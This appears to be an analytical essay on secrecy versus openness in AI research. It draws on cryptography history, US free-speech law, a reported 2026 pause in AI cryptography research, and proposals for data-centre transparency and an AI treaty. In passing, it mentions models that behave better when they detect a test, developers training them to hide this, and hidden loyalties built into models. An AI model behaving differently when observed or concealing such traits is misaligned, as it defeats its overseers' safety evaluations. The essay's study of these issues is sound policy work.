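Misuse of AI often resembles the last row. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. Detectors help, but attackers can train against them. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter the fake news articles it generated, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Defenders may also need publication less than attackers, since a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers who could discover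 the method themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of risky cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

They exclude other benefits of openness from this calculation, including the chance to hold laboratories to account. Their main analysis covers only deliberate misuse. For accidents, they suggest replacing attackers with careless users of a technology, and note that the remedy is then often to fix the technology itself.

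That version suits the fear of losing control of AI. A method that makes models much more capable would mostly help careless developers, and it might give regulators no means of defence. A finding that models behave better when they detect a test would help careless developers less. Regulators would learn from it that some safety cases are unsound, and every company could improve its tests. A developer might misuse the finding by training a model to hide the signs of this behaviour, so the framework does not guarantee that publishing risk evidence is safe. But risk evidence does better than methods on most of the framework's factors.

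### Whether scientists can share too much

Philosophers who use computer models have also questioned openness, because scientists who hear everything may agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) studied the model that Weatherall and colleagues later adapted, in which scientists choose between two actions. In one version everyone sees all the results, and in another the scientists form a ring and see only their neighbours' results. Scientists in the ring settled on the better action more often but took longer.

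When researchers share all their results, one unlucky run of results can persuade the whole community to abandon the better option, and then nobody tests it again. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) gives the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s.

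A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose four scientists each lean very slightly towards a new treatment that works 55% of the time. Each will give it up if they see more failures than successes. They can pool their first results, or each can decide alone before talking to the others.

| Trials per scientist | All four give up after pooling | All four give up after deciding alone |
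|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | Almost never |

If even one scientist keeps testing the treatment, it may still be shown to work. Silence at the start is a great advantage when each scientist runs ten trials, but makes practically no difference when each runs a thousand. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found the same pattern in Zollman's model. Sharing less helped only in a narrow range of hard problems, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the actions.

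Research on catastrophic AI risk may well fall inside it, because few people do the work and the evidence is noisy. But the result gives little support to the commenter's ban. Information spreads slowly around Zollman's ring but eventually reaches everyone, whereas the ban would keep it from the public altogether. Zollman also found in 2010 that scientists with very strong initial beliefs will keep testing different ideas even if they share everything, but may never agree if they share little. The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still disagreed widely after long discussion, so a lack of disagreement is hardly the main problem in this field.

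### Who would hold the power

Some opponents of a severe slowdown fear the people who would enforce it more than they fear AI. A government can control uranium without watching everybody who uses electricity, but AI chips have many ordinary uses, so strict control over them could reach into every industry. Leaders who held that control might use it to stay in power permanently.

A ban on sharing ideas would add to this danger. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but to catch researchers exchanging an algorithm they would have to read messages and listen in on seminars. The researchers best placed to notice a government misusing its AI would also face prison for talking. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that companies will find it harder to build hidden loyalties into their models if they publish how they train them. Openness would restrain a government in the same way.

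Defenders of a slowdown answer that an unrestricted race also concentrates power, since the winner might have AI that nobody else could resist. In a LessWrong discussion under the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of Plan A argued that the risk of authoritarian government counts against the rival plans too, and that Plan A would at least spread frontier AI among more companies and countries and let the public see more of it. The essay's author raises several objections to the plan but welcomes its openness and would be happy to see AI safety advocates stop calling for secrecy.

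This defence works for Plan A but not for the commenter's scheme, which would leave advanced knowledge with two governments and the researchers they cleared. Bostrom's paper contains a simple model of how secrecy favours large groups. Suppose that building advanced AI takes *k* separate ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If neither can learn from outsiders, the group is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to find all *k* ideas.

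If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding each missing idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. The group is then about 7 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why researchers who have to discover everything for themselves would struggle to compete with a large company or a state.

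Openness carries the opposite risk. If everyone knows all the ideas but one, and the last needs little computing power, a small group might find it and gain enormous power before any government could respond. Bostrom also worries that a world with many independent holders of advanced AI could not coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, particularly if attack were easier than defence. Someone who expects AI of the kind Byrnes describes may therefore prefer to trust two governments. They would have less reason to do so if they expected dangerous AI to keep needing data centres, because governments can limit data centres while researchers continue to talk.

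## Legal limits and the attempts to restrict cryptography research

A law like the one the LessWrong commenter wants would probably be challenged in court. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how judges might apply it to AI. They are sympathetic to restrictions. Scher works at MIRI, and both consider licensing AI models and classifying AI research sound policies. But they expect secrecy rules for research to be much harder to defend in court than licences for models.

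They think courts would protect AI research at universities, because many precedents protect academic freedom. Courts would probably protect research inside companies too, though perhaps less strongly. Training algorithms would probably count as speech, since engineers write, read and discuss them. Model weights probably would not, because they are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't use them to explain ideas. The line in American law may therefore fall about where Plan A puts it, with algorithms public and weights secret. The commenter wants to keep the algorithms secret as well.

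### When a court may stop a publication

To stop a paper from being published, the government would need a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. Judges presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers now commonly treat that phrase as the test for whether a prior restraint is allowed.

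An AI paper would rarely meet this legal standard. A new learning algorithm hurts nobody until someone builds a system with it, which may take years. The commenter's 98% estimate of disaster applies to the major laboratories continuing as they are, not to any one publication. If a thousand papers together raised the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each would add a hundredth of a point on average, and a judge could hardly call the harm from one paper certain or immediate. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need hard evidence of destructive power, which it had for nuclear weapons. They saw no comparable demonstration for AI when they wrote in 2025.

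The government's best evidence for a broad ban would be findings about dangerous models, which the ban would keep from the public. A judge can review secret evidence in private, but independent scientists then cannot tell the court about any errors in it.

The commenter proposed prison for people who share knowledge. Punishing someone afterwards is not a prior restraint, but such a law would still single out speech on one subject, so the government would probably have to show that it served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government's case. There, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a speculative future harm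 can be enough to justify a restriction. But that law covered help to particular organisations and left people free to argue for them independently. A ban on explaining learning algorithms to anyone without a clearance would go much further.

Prosecutors may also have to discuss a secret in open court to convict someone of revealing it, so agencies often deal with leaks through dismissals and other internal sanctions.

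Requiring a licence to release a model is easier to defend. If judges treated the requirement as a restriction on speech at all, they would look for clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to appeal to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal, all of which a competent regulator could arrange.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one American court has directly considered whether the government may stop a private person from publishing weapons science. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. Lawyers call this information "born secret".

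In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the design together from public sources and interviews. The magazine wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. At the government's request, Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publication. He thought the article might save another country time in building a bomb, though it would not let a reader build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage an important right, but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights.

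The injunction lasted about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that revealed much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful or whether the government may treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret.

Supporters of a ban on AI research can use Warren's reasoning almost unchanged, since they also think one of the two possible mistakes would be irreversible. But he was ruling on a single article about a weapon that several countries had already tested. The outcome also shows that suppressed information can be rediscovered. If a freelance writer could work out the design from public material, others could too, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to try.

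### Bernstein's encryption program

*Bernstein v. United States* concerned a licensing system for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption system called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. American law then classed encryption software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. Putting the code on the internet counted as exporting it because foreigners could read it there.

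Bernstein sued in 1995, and a district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds and had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, so it never became binding. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a decision on the new rules.

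The case left open whether a better-drafted licence, with deadlines and appeals, would have survived. It also left open the status of object code, the version of a program that only machines read, which Mark and Scher compare to model weights. They note that courts have since upheld many restrictions on software because of what the software does. One court let the government prosecute a man for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactors, and others have upheld limits on code for making untraceable guns. A script for training an AI model both explains a method to people and carries it out, so a court could emphasise either function.

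### Contracts, grants and other countries

The government can restrict what researchers say more easily if they have agreed to the restriction. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency, breaking a written promise. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made him give up his earnings from it. The document that the commenter wants cleared researchers to sign might work similarly. It would not bind a professor who had never signed it and discovered an algorithm alone.

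Agencies that fund research can also require review as a condition of funding, although courts limit how far such conditions may reach beyond the funded work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the wartime power to issue the patent secrecy orders that Gross studied. Officials can use this power without first proving to a judge that disclosure would cause an immediate disaster, but only against people who apply for patents.

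Many other countries make it easier to restrict speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets governments restrict it where this is necessary in a democratic society for national security, so judges weigh the harm to expression against the harm to security. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software to a ministry within two days and has limited what researchers may publish about such flaws. A joint American and Chinese ban on sharing AI research could therefore take effect immediately in China while American courts spent years deciding whether it was legal.

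### The NSA's dispute with the universities

Cryptography is the best test of whether such rules work, because the American government spent more than twenty years trying to control research in it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had the subject largely to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that publishing such work might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyer was unsure whether the university could protect students from prosecution, so Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference himself.

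In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, including an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Both inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

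Some researchers submitted papers and others ignored the scheme. The scheme left the public record largely intact, but it could not stop the release of a paper that somebody was determined to publish. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption, and Xerox agreed. The programmer John Gilmore received a copy and posted it on the internet.

### Why the export controls of the 1990s failed

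Export law gave the government a stronger tool. Companies could sell strong encryption to Americans but generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, Damien Doligez in France found one in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers. Finding a 128-bit key the same way would take about 300 million billion billion times as long.

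The controls failed for several reasons. Programmers in other countries could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so American companies lost sales while foreign customers still got strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export even though the law restricted exports of the software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Online shopping also created a large demand for strong encryption, and Bernstein was winning in court. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

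The export controls still helped the NSA. For years most ordinary people abroad used weak encryption because it was what came with American browsers. This made them less secure, and eventually Americans too. Many websites and browsers kept the weak option long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make them use it.

The restriction worked best on a few large companies with products to sell, and worst on individuals who could share their ideas online. Frontier AI has resembled the first case, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. It will become more like the second if Byrnes is right that somebody will reach human-level AI with small experiments and published papers.

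### Why cryptographers want others to attack their methods

Most of the encryption in use has no proof of security. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, though success would have made them famous. Mill's claim that a belief earns confidence by surviving free challenge is close to a working rule in this field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that confidence has to rest on surviving scrutiny and not on "the absence of attacks". Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

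The history of the Data Encryption Standard shows what closed review can conceal. The NSA helped IBM prepare the standard in the 1970s. IBM's designers protected the cipher against a powerful kind of attack that outsiders did not discover until around 1990, and they kept this quiet at the agency's request. Outsiders suspected sabotage in the part of the cipher that provided this protection, and for years they had no way to check. The agency also favoured a key of only 56 bits, and by 1998 a privately built machine could find such a key in less than three days.

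In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The cipher was secret, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no weakness. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system around the cipher that let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, uses this to argue that official safeguards can create weaknesses. The five experts had been right about the cipher itself, so the episode is also mild evidence that cleared reviewers can do good work on the question they are given.

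The last episode did more harm to the NSA's reputation. The agency influenced a federal standard for generating random numbers, called Dual_EC_DRBG, and outside researchers warned in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 also suggested a back door, and the standards agency, NIST, withdrew the algorithm. The researchers could give their warning only because the algorithm was public.

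Researchers now also use AI models to find attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two that the company's researchers had found this way. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it warned engineers about HAWK before anyone relied on it.

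*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can check some of these results much more easily than others. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. Outsiders can't test a method this way if it only makes an impractical attack somewhat faster, because the attack is still impractical to run. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

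### The pause in AI cryptography research

The open publication of July did not last. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to stop. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and finish it.

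Reuters reported more details on 6 December, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. They also said the agency had shown the companies proposed rules. Under these, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant finding first, and commercial AI models would give users less help finding weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. According to an earlier *New York Times* report, summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026),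 the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it.

This is close to the LessWrong commenter's scheme, applied to one subject. Some people immediately wanted to extend it. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Evan Miyazono, who says he will believe that Washington understands AI once it requires clearances for all research on AI capabilities. Soares remarked that governments can apparently regulate mathematics, after he had spent years hearing that nobody could.

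OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly accepted the government's authority. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thought officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Others objected on three main grounds:

- **Foreign staff.** AI companies employ experts from all over the world. They would have to seek exemptions or reserve important work for Americans, and one of the people who spoke to Reuters said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to research they had done themselves.
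- **Foreign rivals.** Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".
- **The NSA's two jobs.** The agency that would receive every discovery first also spies by breaking codes. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

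Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by 7 December both large technology companies and independent experts were arguing that controls on research would harm national security. The history of the Data Encryption Standard suggests that the third objection is serious but not decisive, since the NSA strengthened that cipher in one respect and weakened it in another. If the NSA saw each new discovery first, it could again choose whether to strengthen or weaken security, and the public would not learn which it chose.

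The government has so far obtained all this without going to court. Judges can treat official pressure on a company as censorship if it amounts to coercion, but somebody has to sue, and the companies have little reason to because they depend on the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A researcher who disagrees with the pause works for an employer that agreed to it, and the First Amendment does not restrain private employers. The strict test from the Pentagon Papers case therefore offers little protection when a few companies do most of the important work and all of them agree to what the government asks.

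### What the public was told

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It called the AI companies' discovery of the weaknesses "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger was large but some way off, but readers had to guess that. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than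 a fifth of its value.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

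| Question | What the public knows | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Do weaknesses exist? | Two companies and the government say so | That the mathematics is right |
| Which algorithms have them? | Not NIST's post-quantum standards | Everything else |
| How bad are they? | No immediate threat | How much easier an attack has become, and how soon it could become practical |
| What should people do? | Move to the post-quantum standards | That the new standards are safer |

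The companies have published a warning but withheld the methods and most of the evidence about the risk. That evidence matters because a "weakness" can be trivial or disastrous. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. An attacker who can try a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key for a method with 128 bits of strength. A weakness that removed two bits would still leave about 2.7 trillion years of work, while one that removed 64 bits would leave about 18 seconds.

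| Bits lost to the new attack | Strength left | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 bits | About 11 trillion years |
| 20 | 108 bits | About 10 million years |
| 48 | 80 bits | About 14 days |

An attack that removes 20 bits of security is about a million times faster than trying every key, but still too slow to be useful. The public cannot tell from the statement how close the findings are to a practical attack, or how quickly further research would bring them closer. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but the public cannot tell whether they found the same ones. It is also unclear whether the findings affect elliptic curves, which matters especially to Bitcoin holders because Bitcoin's signatures depend on them.

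The warning is still useful, because an organisation can act on it by replacing all its old public-key encryption, without knowing which part was weak. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1965 letter was less useful to the public, because it gave no figures and nobody could act on it.

But the replacement has to be secure, and the pause makes that harder to check. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack that its AI had found on certain lattice problems. Several of the new standards are based on lattices. Goldwasser judges that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size and does not threaten systems in use. The best way to find out whether a stronger attack exists is to keep looking, but the companies best equipped to do so have stopped. In the interview where he backed the government, Altman noted that designers make new algorithms resistant partly by searching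 for attacks on them. Academic cryptographers can continue, though with less capable AI.

### Whether secrecy buys enough time

There is a strong case for delaying the publication of methods. Security researchers routinely give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer than patching one program. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Many banks, hospitals and governments will presumably take longer. If the AI companies published a practical attack tomorrow, everyone who had not yet switched would be exposed.

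Goldwasser accepts this argument for withholding discoveries but not for stopping research. A company that continues its research can tell the government when the danger becomes urgent, whereas one that has stopped will learn about it when somebody else does. The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, although both of its authors had reportedly paused their own research.

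The time gained by the pause depends on how far behind the rivals are, and estimates of that gap differ by a factor of four. Counted from October 2026, when Anthropic stopped, they imply these dates.

| Estimated gap between American and Chinese models | Rivals could do the same work by |
|---|---|
| 90 days (cited by one of Reuters' sources) | January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months (the investor Nic Carter) | April to July 2027 |
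| About 12 months (Mowshowitz) | October 2027 |

On the shortest estimate, rivals could find the weaknesses before even Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own systems. On the longest, the two companies would have a few months to spare, but most other organisations would not. The pause does not change these dates much, because a rival with an equally capable model can do the work itself. It mainly prevents rivals from stealing a finished attack sooner. Mowshowitz doubts that this helps much while the companies keep training better models, since a thief could steal the model and have it do the cryptography. He also points out that the longer the pause lasts, the more a resumed effort would break at once, with less warning. He still supports leaving the decision to the government, and thinks a pause could be right if a break would do enough harm.

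Whether to name the affected algorithms is harder to decide than whether to publish the methods. Imagine an organisation with ten systems, five of which use a weak algorithm, that can replace one system a month. If it knows which five are weak, it can replace them all in five months. If it has to choose at random, it will take a little over nine months on average to reach the last of them. Spies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so sensitive data would go on leaking during those extra four months. But naming the algorithms would also show attackers where to concentrate, as the Smyth Report did for Soviet engineers.

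That danger shrinks as organisations finish switching, but outside checking will remain just as valuable. Cryptographers will still want to know whether the hidden mathematics threatens anything else people rely on, including the new standards. Neither company has given a date for publishing the mathematics.

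## Ways to restrict methods while keeping risk evidence public

The pause in AI cryptography research hid the methods of attack together with most of the evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. A government that wanted to slow AI down could try to withhold training methods but let researchers publish test results, accident reports and their own opinions. Two detailed proposals help to show how well this might work. The AI Futures Project's supplement on openness compares four ways of running AI data centres, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban some AI research outright.

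### Four designs for data centres

All four designs must let the United States and China verify their deal without trusting each other, protect model weights from foreign governments' hackers, and keep the best models available to customers. The first three separate inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, which train new ones.

Under total research transparency, a research centre keeps three databases. A sealed one holds the weights, some training data and some settings, and no human may look inside. An internal one holds everything else, including code and the models' chains of thought. The third is public, and anything in the internal database can move there on request. Outsiders bid for space on the outgoing connection, and everyone gets a free copy of whatever the winners extract. Members of the public can also rent computing power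 inside the centre and run experiments on half-trained models, as the company's own researchers do. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that customers' conversations with chatbots are "a separate thing" and would stay private.

The outgoing connection carries only about one megabyte a second, to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Copying a model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, would take 23 days using the whole connection. But a thief would need to hide the copying, and if they could disguise the weights in just 1% of the traffic, it would take more than six years. The "decades" in Alexander's safety case therefore assume a much larger model or a much better-guarded connection. A written description of a new algorithm, at perhaps 50 kilobytes, would get out in a twentieth of a second. As the group intends, the limit protects weights but not methods.

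Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded perimeter alongside American and Chinese auditors. Finished models go to the inference centres. The auditors report on the models' capabilities and any design features that affect safety, and both governments approve the text and can redact it. The researchers sometimes go home, and the group expects most algorithms to leak out through them.

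Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site, unable to leave or send messages. It also prevents auditors from sending out reports, because somebody could hide pieces of the weights in the wording. People outside therefore have to trust the auditors without seeing any of their reasons.

The fourth design is the halt to large-scale research in Plan S. Its inspectors never need to see an algorithm.

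| Design | What leaves the research centre | Who can check a new safety case | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, approved reports, researchers | Staff and auditors, and the public as far as redactions allow | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models | Staff and auditors on site | 14% |
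| Halt | No large-scale research to report | No new safety cases | No estimate |

Filtered transparency would hide methods from the wrong people, though it seems a natural way to conceal them while revealing dangers. The group thinks that researchers who come and go would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their own governments. Unaffiliated scientists have no spies to tell them more, so they would get only the redacted reports. A state planning a covert project would therefore learn much more than a university researcher looking for mistakes in a safety case.

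### What the leak estimates imply

The group calls its percentages very rough guesses. They depend on how much progress comes from ideas that are easy to pass on, such as a new model architecture, and how much comes from large data sets, which are harder to take. The difficulty of taking data probably explains why a third of the progress stays with the companies even when they publish nearly all their research. The group admits that it has no security experts. It also did not estimate how quickly the leaks would happen, which matters because a covert project gains much less from an algorithm that it gets three years late.

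The biggest drop, from 47% to 14%, comes when researchers can no longer go home. This fits the view of RAND, an American research organisation, that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers them harder to protect than model weights, but thinks the problem can be solved.

The percentages are easier to judge as efficiency gains. Suppose the legal laboratories find methods that make training 100 times as efficient, and each percentage is a share of that gain on a logarithmic scale, like the one Gundlach and colleagues used. A covert project that started with the same methods as the laboratories would become about 22 times as efficient under total research transparency, 9 times under filtered transparency and twice under algorithmic security. Moving from total to filtered transparency would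 cut the project's efficiency by a factor of about 2.5.

The shortage of chips would hold a covert project back much more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *Plan A*, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, while legal AI research has about 100 million, or 200 times as many. In a list of open questions published a day later, the group estimated that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence about six times slower.

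This handicap helps explain why the group fears poor regulation more than covert projects. A covert project that steals an algorithm still lacks chips, but a company that gets an unsound safety case approved has plenty. The group also thinks it would be extremely hard to keep algorithms from a determined state, so a government could give up public scrutiny and still lose the secrets. The group would rather there were fewer new algorithms to steal. Under Plan A, regulators limit how fast companies improve their methods and steer them towards improvements that work only with a great deal of computing power, so that a covert project could hardly use them.

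The AI Futures Project is far from certain about this. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and it lists filtered transparency as a variant that might be easier to achieve politically. It expects leading companies and much of the American government to dislike full publication because that would give their methods to competitors and to China.

The argument also fails if somebody finds an algorithm that needs few chips, as Byrnes expects. Guarding a research centre also wouldn't stop people from using newly published methods to improve models whose weights are already public, a related danger that one reader of the plan raised.

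Another reader doubted that regulators could use so much information. In their example, an Indian company publishes a paper on a data set that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics write to the American regulator because they suspect the data set has also made the model cleverer. The regulator is also receiving letters about a biased European model, an overly persuasive Brazilian one, and an ocean data centre that is harming fish. Publication gives experts a chance to spot a problem, but an official still has to recognise which letter matters.

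### MIRI's draft agreement

The fourth design does not restrict small-scale research, which the LessWrong commenter most wanted to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict that research too. Under the draft, written at MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from inspectors of both countries. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

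The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but thinks the limits on chips would otherwise become less effective over time. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then in a little over four years the one-week run would produce a model as capable as the two-year run would today. At the slower rate that Forethought calculated for very small budgets, this would take about seven years. A single invention on the scale of the transformer could suddenly shorten that time, and a different kind of AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

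Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials sort the restricted work into two classes, controlled and banned. Governments monitor controlled research and make it available to the coalition's technical body. Nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research.

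Warnings and most evidence about existing models fall outside these definitions. For example, showing that a model deceives its testers would not make anyone's training more efficient. Work in fields such as medicine and climate modelling also remains legal.

Alignment research has less protection, because Article VIII does not explicitly exempt it. Article IV lets officials make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these cover training runs, not publication. A researcher might regard a paper on how a model represents its goals as safety research, while an official might regard it as banned because it could also help engineers train a stronger model. Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling, and quick answers would reduce the chilling effect. But the head of that body could also immediately change which research is banned, citing security. The change could last up to thirty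 days, or longer if the American and Chinese governments both consented.

This uncertainty could make the halt harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts broadly agree that their methods work on superintelligence. If safety researchers leave out anything that might count as a banned method, evidence for lifting the restrictions will accumulate more slowly, and people outside the coalition will have less reason to believe it.

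To catch people doing banned research, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team thinks this is feasible because few people would need monitoring. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences draw about 70,000 people. Watching 5,000 people is much less intrusive than reading everybody's messages, but these are also the people best able to tell the public that an official safety claim is wrong. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. A researcher might hesitate to criticise that government's AI programme in front of its officials.

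### When two governments share a secret

A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the commenter's scheme would let the American and Chinese governments each run a secret method covertly, probably with more chips and knowledge than any private group. The participant suggested two possible answers. The first is that both governments might fear misaligned superintelligence so much that neither would build it, even knowing the other could do so undetected. That requires more fear than the original deal did, because under the deal each side can at least check that the other is complying. The second is that supporters might accept that the deal will collapse at this point, and value secrecy only because it gives people more time before then and keeps the method away from lone individuals. The commenter's reply is closest to the second answer.

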